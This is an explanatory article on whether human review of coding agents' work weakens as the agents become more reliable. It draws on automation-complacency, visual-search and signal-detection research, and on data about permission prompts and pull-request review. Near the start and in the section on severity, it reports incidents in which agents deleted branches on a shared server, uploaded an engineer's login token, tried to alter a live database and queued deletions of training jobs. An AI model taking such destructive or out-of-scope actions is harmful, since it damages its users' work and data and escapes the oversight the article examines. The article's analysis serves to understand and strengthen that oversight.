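# Does human review get worse as coding agents become more reliable?

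## What does it mean for human review to get worse?

Coding agents are AI systems that write and change code and run commands over many steps on their own. Given a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug, an agent reads the existing files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if something fails. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. People are still responsible for the code, so companies and open-source projects expect someone to check the agents' work.

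Some of that checking happens before the agent acts, through permission prompts, which ask a person to approve or refuse a single action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks in Manual mode before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The errors to catch at this stage are harmful actions by the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log: one agent deleted branches (parallel versions of a project's code) on a shared server after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted to alter a live database.

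The rest happens after the agent has written the code. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that someone normally reviews before it is merged, or added to the project. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes, and a project's administrators can require approvals before anyone merges. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises a thorough check of every pull request from Copilot, the site's own agent. If a project requires approvals, they must come from someone other than the person who asked Copilot for the work.

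A person no longer has to do either check. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, judges the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in this mode from August 2026. On GitHub, project owners can also let an AI reviewer's approval count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). A recorded approval therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a person reviewed the action or the code.

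### Escaped errors

Let N be the number of changes or actions that come up for review in some period. The error rate, p, is the share of them that contain an error a reviewer ought to stop. The detection rate, d, is the share of those errors that the human reviewer catches. An escaped error is one that passes human review. Out of N changes, N × p contain an error, the reviewer catches a share d of these, and the rest get through:

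escaped errors = N × p × (1 − d)

For simplicity, the formula assumes that a change contains either one error or none. Applying the words "ought to stop" also takes judgement. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and the agent issued a command that would delete them on the shared server. The command was valid, but issuing it was an error because the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine. Nobody can determine p from the code alone, which is one reason so few studies report it.

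The detection rate also depends on how many changes people look at, since a reviewer cannot catch an error in a change that nobody opens. If people look at a share c of the changes and catch a share r of the errors in them, then d is roughly c × r, provided that errors are equally common in the changes people look at and the ones they don't. The value of c can be low. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in open-source projects and found no recorded review on 61% of them. Where reviews existed, AI agents had often written all of them, and by the paper's counts a person took part in only about 16% of all pull requests. At that coverage, a reviewer who caught 70% of the errors in what they read would catch about 11% of the errors overall. The true figure may be higher, because a maintainer can read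 a change and merge it without leaving a review. Coverage can also improve. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which averages within each project before comparing across projects, found that the share of agent pull requests without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Human review is getting worse" may mean that scrutiny per change is falling, that the detection rate is falling, or that more errors are escaping. Scrutiny is the effort spent examining a change or action, whether or not it finds anything, and the detection rate is the share of errors that reviewers catch. Any one of these three things can happen without the others. A reviewer who stops reading documentation files but still reads the database code closely spends less effort and may catch just as much. A reviewer who spends half an hour on every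 change will catch a smaller share of the errors if the changes grow longer or the mistakes become subtler. If scrutiny per change and the detection rate hold steady while the agent produces three times as many changes with the same rate of errors, three times as many errors escape.

Practitioners' accounts tend to shift between claims about scrutiny and claims about detection. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, reports that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for software in live use, because the agents have become more reliable. This is a claim about scrutiny. He also worries that each piece of correct code he did not watch closely makes him more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment. That is a prediction about detection, which he presents as a risk and does not claim to have observed.

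The software consultancy Thoughtworks warned in *Complacency with AI-generated code* (2024) that a few good experiences with an assistant tempt people to be less vigilant. When it updated the warning in April 2025, it pointed to a rise in duplicated and quickly rewritten code across the industry. But that rise is evidence about the code that ends up in projects, which depends on N, p and d together. Duplicated code could increase because assistants write more of it, even if reviewers are as watchful as before.

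*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that reviewers of agent-written code end up approving it because it looks right and the tests pass, that the review queue grows as agents speed up, and that human review under these conditions no longer improves quality. The first two claims are about effort and workload. They don't establish the third, which requires a detection rate close to zero, because hurried reviewers may or may not still catch the mistakes that matter most.

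*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose management had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. Scrutiny per change clearly declined, but reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of the total. Reverts therefore give no sign of a sudden rise in escaped errors per change, although the paper notes that they are a poor measure of such errors because many defects never lead to a revert, and the records don't include the detection rate. A steady share of a much larger volume also means more reverts in absolute terms.

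### When weaker review cancels the gain from better agents

An invented example shows how reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors while fewer errors escape. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 changes, 20% of them with an error, and reviewers catch 70% of the errors. 60 of the 200 errors escape. A better agent produces another 1,000 changes with an error rate of 2%, and the reviewers, who now seldom find anything, catch only 40% of the errors. This time, 12 of the 20 errors escape. The share of errors missed doubles from 30% to 60%, but the number that escape falls by 80%.

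| Case | Changes (N) | Error rate (p) | Errors present | Detection rate (d) | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 70% | 60 |
| Better agent, review unchanged | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 70% | 6 |
| Better agent, weaker review | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| Better agent, review catches nothing | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| Better agent, review catches nothing, volume up 3.1 times | 3,100 | 2% | 62 | 0% | 62 |

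Whether review "got worse" here depends on the comparison. The project ends up with 48 fewer errors than it had with the earlier agent, but six more than it would have had with the better agent if reviewers had kept up their old detection rate. Both comparisons are fair, and they don't contradict each other.

How bad would review have to become to wipe out the gain altogether? Escaped errors rise when the new N × p × (1 − d) exceeds the old one. Rearranged, that condition is

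(old p ÷ new p) < (new N ÷ old N) × (1 − new d) ÷ (1 − old d)

The left side is the factor by which the error rate has fallen. The right side is largest when the new detection rate is zero, which leaves

(old p ÷ new p) < (volume growth) ÷ (1 − old d)

With constant volume and an old detection rate of 70%, the right side is 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. If the agent's error rate has fallen by more than a factor of 3.3, fewer errors escape than before even if reviewers catch nothing, because the agent now makes fewer errors in total than used to escape. In the example, the error rate fell tenfold, well past this threshold.

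When the agent improves less, a smaller decline in review can cancel the gain. If the error rate had fallen only from 20% to 10%, the better agent would have made 100 errors per 1,000 changes, and more than 60 of them would have escaped review once the detection rate dropped below 40%.

Growth in volume matters just as much. At the 3.1-fold growth that He and colleagues recorded, the threshold rises from 3.3 to about 10.3, so a tenfold improvement in the agent no longer rules out an increase in escaped errors. The last row of the table shows 62 escaped errors, compared with the original 60. The median pull request at that company also grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer changes have more places for an error, so the error rate per pull request, which is p in the formula, may fall less than the rate per line.

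A low old detection rate has the opposite effect, because reviewers who caught few errors to begin with can't miss many more. If d was 10%, the threshold at constant volume is only 1.1, so a modest improvement in the agent outweighs the loss even if reviewers stop catching errors altogether.

Errors differ in severity, which the counts above ignore. Anthropic grades the harm done by agents' actions from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. In one incident it reports having prevented, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Suppose each of the 60 errors that escaped under the earlier agent took an hour to repair. If 11 of the 12 that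 escaped under the better agent also took an hour and the last took 200, total repair time would rise from 60 hours to 211 even though fewer errors escaped. A full account needs a separate p and d for each level of severity, because an average detection rate of 40% could come from reviewers who stop nearly every catastrophe and let trivial errors through, or from reviewers who do the reverse.

### Does the detection rate depend on the error rate?

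The central question is whether d depends on p, that is, whether people catch a smaller share of an agent's errors because the agent makes fewer of them. If d stays constant, escaped errors fall in proportion to the error rate, and a more reliable agent brings its full benefit. If d falls as p falls, part of that benefit is lost, and reviewers are less likely to catch each remaining error. A fall in d over time would not by itself show that reliability caused it, since heavier workloads or longer changes could also lower d. Nor would it prove that reviewers are careless, because those who rarely find errors may have good reason to spend less effort looking.

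Most of the available data record neither p nor d. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked approvals, requests for changes and comments by people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, but they acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality. Bodkin and colleagues count human review comments per line of code, a proxy for attention. Totals of merged work are even less informative. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that Stripe's internal agents produce more than 1,300 pull requests a week, and points out that such a figure does not show how deep the review was or what defects it missed.

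An approval rate can rise because the agent has improved, even if review has not got worse. If a reviewer approves every sound change and refuses every error they notice, the approval rate equals 1 − p × d. In the worked example, that is 86% with the earlier agent. With the better agent, it would be 98.6% if review had stayed as good as before, and 99.2% with the weaker review. The decline in detection therefore accounts for only 0.6 percentage points of the rise, and the agent's improvement accounts for the rest. Similarly, users approve 97% of Claude Code permission prompts, which Anthropic reads as a sign of reflexive clicking. Careful users would produce the same rate if they refused every bad action and about 3% of the actions were bad.

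Measuring d requires knowing where the errors are, and the surest way to know is to plant them. Anthropic did this in a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. This is a real detection rate, but Anthropic had a competing product feature to recommend, and the testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own at risk. The study also doesn't show whether d depends on p, because every tester met one planted danger and the study did not compare people using a reliable agent with people using an unreliable one.

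## What happened in experiments that made automation more reliable?

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have compared how well people supervise more and less reliable automation, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. In a typical experiment, a computer program watches equipment for faults but is set up in advance to miss some of them, and the participants have to catch those. Because the experimenters know when every fault occurs, they can calculate the participants' true detection rate.

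Reliability in these studies usually means the share of faults that the automation handles correctly. If an alarm reports 90% of faults, then p, the share it misses, is 10%, and d is the share of those missed faults that the person notices.

### Constant and alternating reliability

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant-reliability system were catching substantially fewer of its failures than those whose system alternated.

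A year earlier, the same group had described the procedure in more detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report on 24 adults. The screen showed four meters with moving pointers, and 16 malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. At the high reliability level, the automation caught 14 malfunctions (87.5%) and left two for the participant. At the low level, it caught nine (56.25%) and left seven. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. The researchers warned participants that the automation was not completely reliable, but also told them to concentrate on steering and fuel. After the fourth block, participants whose automation alternated between the two levels caught more than 80% of its failures, while the detection rate of those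 whose automation stayed at one level remained low. When the researchers shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-level group improved but still detected fewer malfunctions than the alternating group.

The researchers had predicted this result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that every later encounter of the same kind strengthens that view. Automation that performs the same way in every block gives people no reason to revise their first impression that it can handle the gauges, whereas changing performance keeps that impression from becoming fixed.

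This does not yet show that people catch a smaller share of errors when automation makes fewer of them, because the experiment compared steady automation with changeable automation, and reliability averaged about 72% across the participants in each group. The 1992 report also compared people whose automation was always 87.5% reliable (two failures per block) with those whose automation was always 56.25% reliable (seven failures per block). It found no significant difference, which surprised the researchers. But each of these subgroups can have had only about six members, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

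### Does a higher level of reliability lower the detection rate?

Other experiments did find an effect of the level of reliability itself. May and colleagues, also in 1993, found that people detected more of the automation's failures when it was less reliable, although even then they did worse than people who monitored the system without automation. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots using automation with low, moderate and high reliability. They reported more complacency, which they defined as an inability to detect malfunctions, when reliability was constantly high.

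*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) tested reliabilities of 87%, 98% and 99.7%, because alarms that miss one fault in eight are a poor model of equipment that people trust with their lives. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring its displays over three sessions of roughly 100 minutes each. The more reliable the system was, the fewer of its misses they caught and the longer they took to respond. One of the two experiments tested whether people noticed a single automation failure over the three sessions, which is closer to supervising a system that almost never fails. Detection is harder to measure this way, because each person gives only one hit or miss, so a detection rate can be calculated only for the whole group.

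Accounts of this research differ on whether performance kept falling with experience. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), the dissertation behind the research, states that people's monitoring of highly reliable systems kept getting worse as they gained experience. But Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, say the 2007 paper found no effect of time on task. Bailey's own summary deserves more weight, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on this finding.

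Onnasch and colleagues also ran an experiment with 65 engineering students. A control group monitored four engine gauges without an alarm. The other four groups each had an alarm that announced 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% of the failures. All participants steered and managed fuel at the same time, and each faced 48 engine failures over three ten-minute blocks. The researchers measured how many failures the person and the alarm detected together, because the two share the job. This joint rate was 73.2% without an alarm and rose from 90.7% with the least reliable alarm to 95.8% with the most reliable one.

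These figures also allow an estimate of how well the people did on their own. Suppose that participants dealt with every failure the alarm announced. If R is the alarm's reliability, then

joint detection = R + (1 − R) × d

and so d = (joint detection − R) ÷ (1 − R). For the best alarm, that is (95.83 − 93.75) ÷ 6.25, or 33%.

| Alarm reliability | Failures the alarm missed, per person | Joint detection | Implied detection rate of the person (d) | Failures nobody caught, per person |
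|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 48 | 73.2% | 73% | 12.8 |
| 68.75% | 15 | 90.7% | 70% | 4.5 |
| 75% | 12 | 92.5% | 70% | 3.6 |
| 87.5% | 6 | 93.3% | 46% | 3.2 |
| 93.75% | 3 | 95.8% | 33% | 2.0 |

On this estimate, of the failures their alarm missed, people with the best alarm caught less than half the share that people with the worst alarm caught. Even so, fewer than half as many failures got past both person and alarm with the best alarm as with the worst. The invented example of the better coding agent had the same pattern.

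The estimate is fragile, however, because the group with the best alarm faced only 39 unannounced failures in total. Also, if people failed to act on just 2% of the alarms, their estimated detection rate would be about 75% with the least reliable alarm and 63% with the most reliable one, a much smaller decline. The differences in joint detection between the four alarm groups were not statistically significant.

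The improvement in joint detection is weak evidence that people were still watching well. Between the worst alarm and the best, p fell by a factor of five. With an earlier detection rate of 70%, the threshold from the previous section is about 3.3, so fewer failures would have escaped even if people with the best alarm had ignored the gauges completely. Wickens and Dixon, in a 2007 meta-analysis of 22 studies cited by Onnasch and colleagues, also found that people and automation together performed better as the automation became more reliable. That suggests fewer errors escaped, but it doesn't show whether people's detection rate changed.

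### Attention moves to the other tasks

The usual explanation for weaker monitoring is that people have several tasks competing for their attention. If they check a gauge that already has an alarm, they have less attention for steering. As the automation proves reliable, people come to trust it and spend more of their attention on tasks where their own actions matter. Consistent with this, Bailey found that trust rose with reliability and that monitoring got worse as trust rose.

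The best evidence that competition between tasks matters comes from Parasuraman and colleagues' 1993 paper, in which people whose only task was monitoring detected the automation's failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. In a 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears mainly when manual tasks compete with the automated one, and that people tend to favour the manual tasks. They added that favouring the manual tasks can be a sensible strategy when the automation rarely fails.

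Onnasch and colleagues used an eye tracker to measure the shift in attention. People with the two most reliable alarms spent a small, steady share of their time looking at the engine gauges. People with the least reliable alarm, and those with no alarm, looked at the gauges more and more over the three blocks. The extra monitoring hurt the steering of the group with the least reliable alarm. Their average error started lower than every other group's but grew from 118 to 127 units, while the other groups' steering improved.

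When asked how reliable their alarm was, the group with the 93.75% reliable alarm estimated 87% on average. They underestimated their alarm and still looked at the gauges less than others did. Complacency means checking automation less than its actual failures warrant, so spending a smaller share of time on the gauges doesn't establish complacency. Someone would have to work out how much checking the failures warranted, given how bad it would be to miss a failure and how bad it would be to steer poorly.

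### What a first failure does

Unlike an alarm that stays silent when it misses a fault, a coding agent that makes a mistake hands over finished work that looks like all its other work, and a person has to decide whether to accept it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied a situation closer to this one in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis. The students could check it by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs to reveal the readings before accepting it or ordering a different repair. The researchers had trained them for hours, told them that the aid was not perfect and instructed them to check its diagnoses.

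In the first of two experiments, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses over three blocks before its first wrong one. Of the 42 people who had an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis and 24 (57%) detected the error. Of the 14 people who diagnosed the same fault without an aid, 13 (93%) got it right.

The second experiment, with 88 students, tested how seeing the aid fail affects whether people accept a later wrong diagnosis. The aid gave half the participants a wrong diagnosis at the start. Everyone then saw a run of correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 people who had never seen the aid fail (20%) accepted this wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (5%).

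The early failure also made people check the aid more thoroughly in the meantime. In the longer version of the experiment, people who had seen the aid fail looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. After the failure, their trust in the aid dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they did not check less as their trust returned.

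Manzey and colleagues interpret these results as two feedback loops. Each correct diagnosis adds a little trust, which makes checking seem less necessary. If skipping a check has no bad consequence, the person learns that skipping is safe. A failure has the opposite effect, and a much larger one than a single success.

Participants saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. The researchers expected the longer run to make people less careful, but it made no significant difference, which doesn't fit the first loop. Among those who had never seen a failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after the short run and three of 22 after the long one, a small difference opposite to the expected direction. So the experiment supports the claim that people check less well when they have never seen the automation fail, but not the claim that their checking keeps getting worse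 with every further success, at least within a couple of hours.

Many of the people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. In the first experiment, 11 of the 18 had done so. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas people who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't match. In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked participants what they had just seen. Five of the 11 who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened everything necessary, but four of these five could not recall it correctly. Three remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it had been far too low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A log may therefore show that someone opened every relevant reading even though they missed the error.

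### Better advice and worse decisions

In experiments so far, more reliable automation has generally led to fewer errors overall, even when people watched it less closely. In one economics experiment on hiring, however, the loss of attention outweighed the gain in reliability. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. He gave some recruiters, chosen at random, recommendations from an AI whose quality varied between recruiters. He registered his predictions before running the experiment.

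The predictions came from a mathematical model of effort. In the model, a recruiter's own judgement changes the outcome only when the AI is wrong. A better AI is wrong less often, so the recruiter gains less from reading carefully. Once the AI is good enough, recruiters stop contributing anything of their own, and the AI replaces their judgement instead of supporting it as intended. A better algorithm can then lead to worse decisions than a weaker one that keeps recruiters making an effort.

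The recruiters behaved much as the model predicted. According to Big Think, recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and made worse assessments than those with the poorer AI. Recruiters with the poorer AI were more critical of it and got better at using it over time.

A hypothetical example shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose one AI is right about 85% of candidates, and recruiters accept all its recommendations. They make 15 mistakes per 100 candidates. Another AI is right about only 75%, but its users catch half of its errors and never overrule good advice, so they make 12.5 mistakes. The better AI cuts errors by a factor of about 1.7, but it would need to cut them by a factor of 2 to make up for users no longer catching half of them. The fivefold improvement in Onnasch and colleagues' experiment was too large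 for this kind of reversal.

Dell'Acqua's result concerns effort and the accuracy of final decisions, which are not quite the same as the detection rate. Recruiters can become less accurate by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice, but only accepting bad advice is a failure to catch an error. Still, the recruiters reportedly put in less effort and blindly accepted recommendations, which both suggest a lower detection rate. They were also professionals doing a version of their normal work.

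### Noticing that a reliable system has become worse

Automation can also become less reliable. An update may make an AI model worse at some tasks without any announcement, leaving users to notice the change from its mistakes. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. The aid was 75% or 90% reliable at first. After a training phase, its reliability stayed the same or dropped by five or ten percentage points, and participants pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable.

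After 100 trials, an aid that had started at 75% accuracy had to drop by an estimated 2.5 points for half of the people to report a problem, while one that had started at 90% had to drop by 4.6 points. The coefficients of the statistical model suggest a milder explanation than complacency, which is that people used to the better aid wanted more evidence before reporting a problem. With no drop, a typical participant used to the 75% aid would wrongly report a deterioration about 31% of the time, compared with 9% for someone used to the 90% aid. With a ten-point drop, both would usually report it, at 91% and 94% respectively. The same drop is also proportionally larger for a better aid, because falling from 90% to 80% doubles the number of errors, while falling from 75% to 65% increases it by 40%.

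### How gauges differ from code

None of these experiments asked people to review code, and the differences between the tasks could make the results overstate or understate the problem in code review. A gauge failure in the flight simulation lasted only ten seconds, so someone who was looking at the fuel tanks at that moment lost the chance to catch it. A faulty line in a pull request stays where it is, and the reviewer can come back to it later or ask a colleague. The flight experiments therefore probably exaggerate how much a brief lapse of attention affects code review. They more closely resemble a permission prompt, which interrupts other work and which a person can dismiss in a second.

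The finding that people monitor well when they have nothing else to do may not carry over to code review. A shifted pointer on a gauge is easy to recognise once somebody looks at it, but a coding error may be a missing check or a wrong assumption about another part of the program. A reviewer can read the line several times without noticing the problem. Setting aside uninterrupted time for review removes the competing task, but the reviewer still has to reason about the code to find the error.

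Manzey and colleagues found some evidence that people skip harder checks first. Their participants looked at 97.6% of the necessary information when a diagnosis took two readings to verify. This fell to 91.1% for the most complex faults, where they also had to intervene in the system and see how it responded. The people who skipped most of these interventions were those whose aid would carry out the whole repair as soon as they confirmed the diagnosis. The nearest equivalent in code review is running the changed program and trying to break it, rather than reading the changes and approving them.

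Code reviewers also learn about their mistakes much more slowly than participants in the flight simulation, where the pointer moved back to the centre as soon as someone pressed the right key. A bug missed in review may be found months later, by someone else, or never. In the account of two feedback loops, this delay matters a great deal because a failure can restore a person's vigilance only if they hear about it. Until then, a reviewer who approved a faulty change has good reason to count it as a success. The benefit of an early failure was one of the clearest laboratory results, but it could be much weaker in a project where nobody traces bugs back to the reviewers who missed them.

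Most of the participants were students or other people who had learned the task that week, and the experiments lasted hours. Manzey and colleagues note that outside the laboratory such effects develop over months and years. With more experience, reviewers might learn where an agent tends to go wrong, or they might become more complacent. A coding agent's reliability will probably vary over that time too, because companies keep replacing the underlying models, and an agent that handles routine fixes well may do badly on an unfamiliar codebase. Going by the 1993 experiment, this variation could help keep reviewers alert, if they notice it.

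Even with better laboratory tasks, these results would be hard to interpret. Making automation more reliable also makes its failures rarer, and people tend to miss rare targets even in searches that involve no automation. Someone who misses one of a reliable alarm's few failures may have trusted the alarm too much, or may have become worse at spotting failures because they so rarely found one.

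## Are errors missed more often because they are rare?

Visual search experiments separate the effect of rarity from the effect of trust in automation, because people search without automated help. They look for a target in each picture, and the experimenters vary the share of pictures that contain one, called the prevalence. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. In code review, the targets are errors, prevalence corresponds to the error rate p, and the share of targets found corresponds to the detection rate d.

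*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) is the best-known demonstration that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a rough imitation of baggage screening, people looked for tools among other objects in cluttered, overlapping pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also answered "absent" much faster when tools were rare. In 2007, Wolfe's group repeated the experiment with realistic X-rays of bags, and misses rose from 20% when half the bags contained a target to 46% when 2% did.

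As with more reliable automation, people missed fewer targets in total when targets were rarer. In 1,000 pictures, they missed about three of ten targets at the lower prevalence and 35 of 500 at the higher one. But people in visual search experiments miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even though they can usually look for as long as they like, unlike those watching the gauges.

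### Radiologists and airport screeners

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the effect occurs among experts doing their normal job. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms (breast X-rays), half of which showed a cancer, to the workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They did this gradually enough that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each mammogram was read by one radiologist, and the group missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours and missed 12% of the same cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

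The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Wrongly reporting a cancer in the clinic brings a healthy woman back for more tests, but in the laboratory it had no consequences, so the radiologists were freer to report cancers there. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They add that nobody can run a test that changes only prevalence, because radiologists would notice immediately if half their patients had cancer, and a laboratory version at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal mammograms.

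Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that airport security staff miss threats more often when threats are rare. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of bags, and threats were rare in every set except the fourth. They detected threats better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again. Practice may explain some of the improvement in the fifth set, since it came last.

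### Sensitivity and the criterion

Someone may miss an error because they cannot tell it from correct work, or because they suspect an error but decide the suspicion is too weak to report. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, separates these two explanations. Sensitivity is the ability to tell an error from correct work, and the criterion is how much evidence a person needs before reporting an error.

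Suppose a reviewer gives every change a score for how suspicious it looks. Correct changes score 0 on average and faulty ones score 2, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer's sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, here 2. The criterion is the score above which the reviewer objects.

With a criterion of 1.5, the reviewer catches 69% of the errors and objects to 6.7% of the sound changes. With a criterion of 2.25, the reviewer catches 40% of the errors and objects to 1.2% of the sound changes. For 1,000 changes, of which 20 contain an error, the results are:

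| Criterion | Sensitivity | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms (sound changes stopped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 14 | 6 | 65 |
| 2.25 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 12 |

The reviewer is equally good at telling sound code from faulty code in both rows. A higher criterion is usually called stricter because the reviewer needs more evidence before objecting, but it makes the reviewer more lenient towards the code.

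The stricter criterion lets six more errors through but avoids 53 false alarms, so it is the better of the two unless a missed error does more than about nine times as much harm as a false alarm. If 20% of the changes contained an error, the same shift would let 58 more errors through and avoid only 44 false alarms. Reviewers who need more evidence before objecting to a reliable agent's work may therefore be behaving sensibly, unless the errors they let through are serious enough to justify more false alarms.

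Experiments suggest that rarity mostly affects people's criterion (how much evidence they need before reporting a target) rather than their sensitivity (how well they distinguish targets from non-targets). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1–30%) with medium prevalence (40–60%) from 29 publications. At low prevalence, people's criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect. The difference in sensitivity was only 0.13 and was not statistically significant. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

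The true shift may be somewhat smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also found about 140 comparisons that met their conditions, but fewer than half had usable data.

The radiologists may be a partial exception to the finding about sensitivity. They wrongly reported cancer in 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. Combined with the miss rates, these figures imply a sensitivity of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a stricter criterion alone would not explain the extra misses in the clinic. This estimate is uncertain because the difference between the two false-alarm rates was not statistically significant.

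If only the criterion has changed, a company can get reviewers to catch more errors by encouraging them to object more readily, though they will also raise more false alarms. If sensitivity has fallen, reviewers are worse at telling which changes are faulty as well.

### Stopping the search early

Rarity also affects how long people look. In a model that Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010, a searcher has a criterion and also a quitting threshold, which determines how long they search before concluding that nothing is there. People give up sooner when targets are rare, so they may never look at the target, and then even a very lenient criterion would not help them report it.

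Eye-tracking studies support this account. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each picture as targets become rarer. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017), 141 students searched for a letter T among similar-looking Ls, with a T present in 10% of the displays. Students who took longer to answer "absent" were much more accurate (a correlation of 0.79).

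Requiring reviewers to spend a minimum time on each change might not reduce missed errors. When experimenters forced people to wait before answering in difficult searches, they missed just as many targets. People who are waiting for a button to become active probably use the time differently from people who choose to keep looking. In some kinds of search, people may also miss rare targets for reasons other than quitting early. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes early quitting as the cause in moving displays.

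A third explanation is that people see the target but press "absent" out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff proposed this in 2007, after the low-prevalence effect disappeared in an experiment that let people correct their previous answer. Peltier and Becker report that other researchers failed to replicate this result, and that Mitroff later published a study that found the effect. If the result did hold, it would be encouraging for software teams, because an undo button on approvals is easy to add.

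### Reviewers seldom learn what they missed

In some search experiments, people get a message after every picture saying whether they answered correctly. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards a stricter criterion when targets are rare was 0.97 standard deviations larger with this feedback than without it (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). Their explanation is that nearly every message then confirms that "absent" was the right answer, which strengthens the expectation that there is nothing to find. People who get no messages have to guess how rare the targets are, and may suspect that they are overlooking some.

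In separate experiments on spotting road hazards, matching unfamiliar faces and identifying cancerous blood cells, rarity made people miss more targets only when they received feedback. Code reviewers mostly work without such feedback, because they hear about missed bugs late or never. Laboratory experiments with constant feedback therefore probably exaggerate how much rarity increases missed bugs in code review.

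In some tasks where people classify one item at a time without feedback, rarity has the reverse effect. As examples of a category become rarer, people start to include things they would previously have left out. A reviewer who seldom sees a serious bug might similarly start objecting to minor style issues. The number of comments would then stay high even if the reviewer caught no more of the serious errors.

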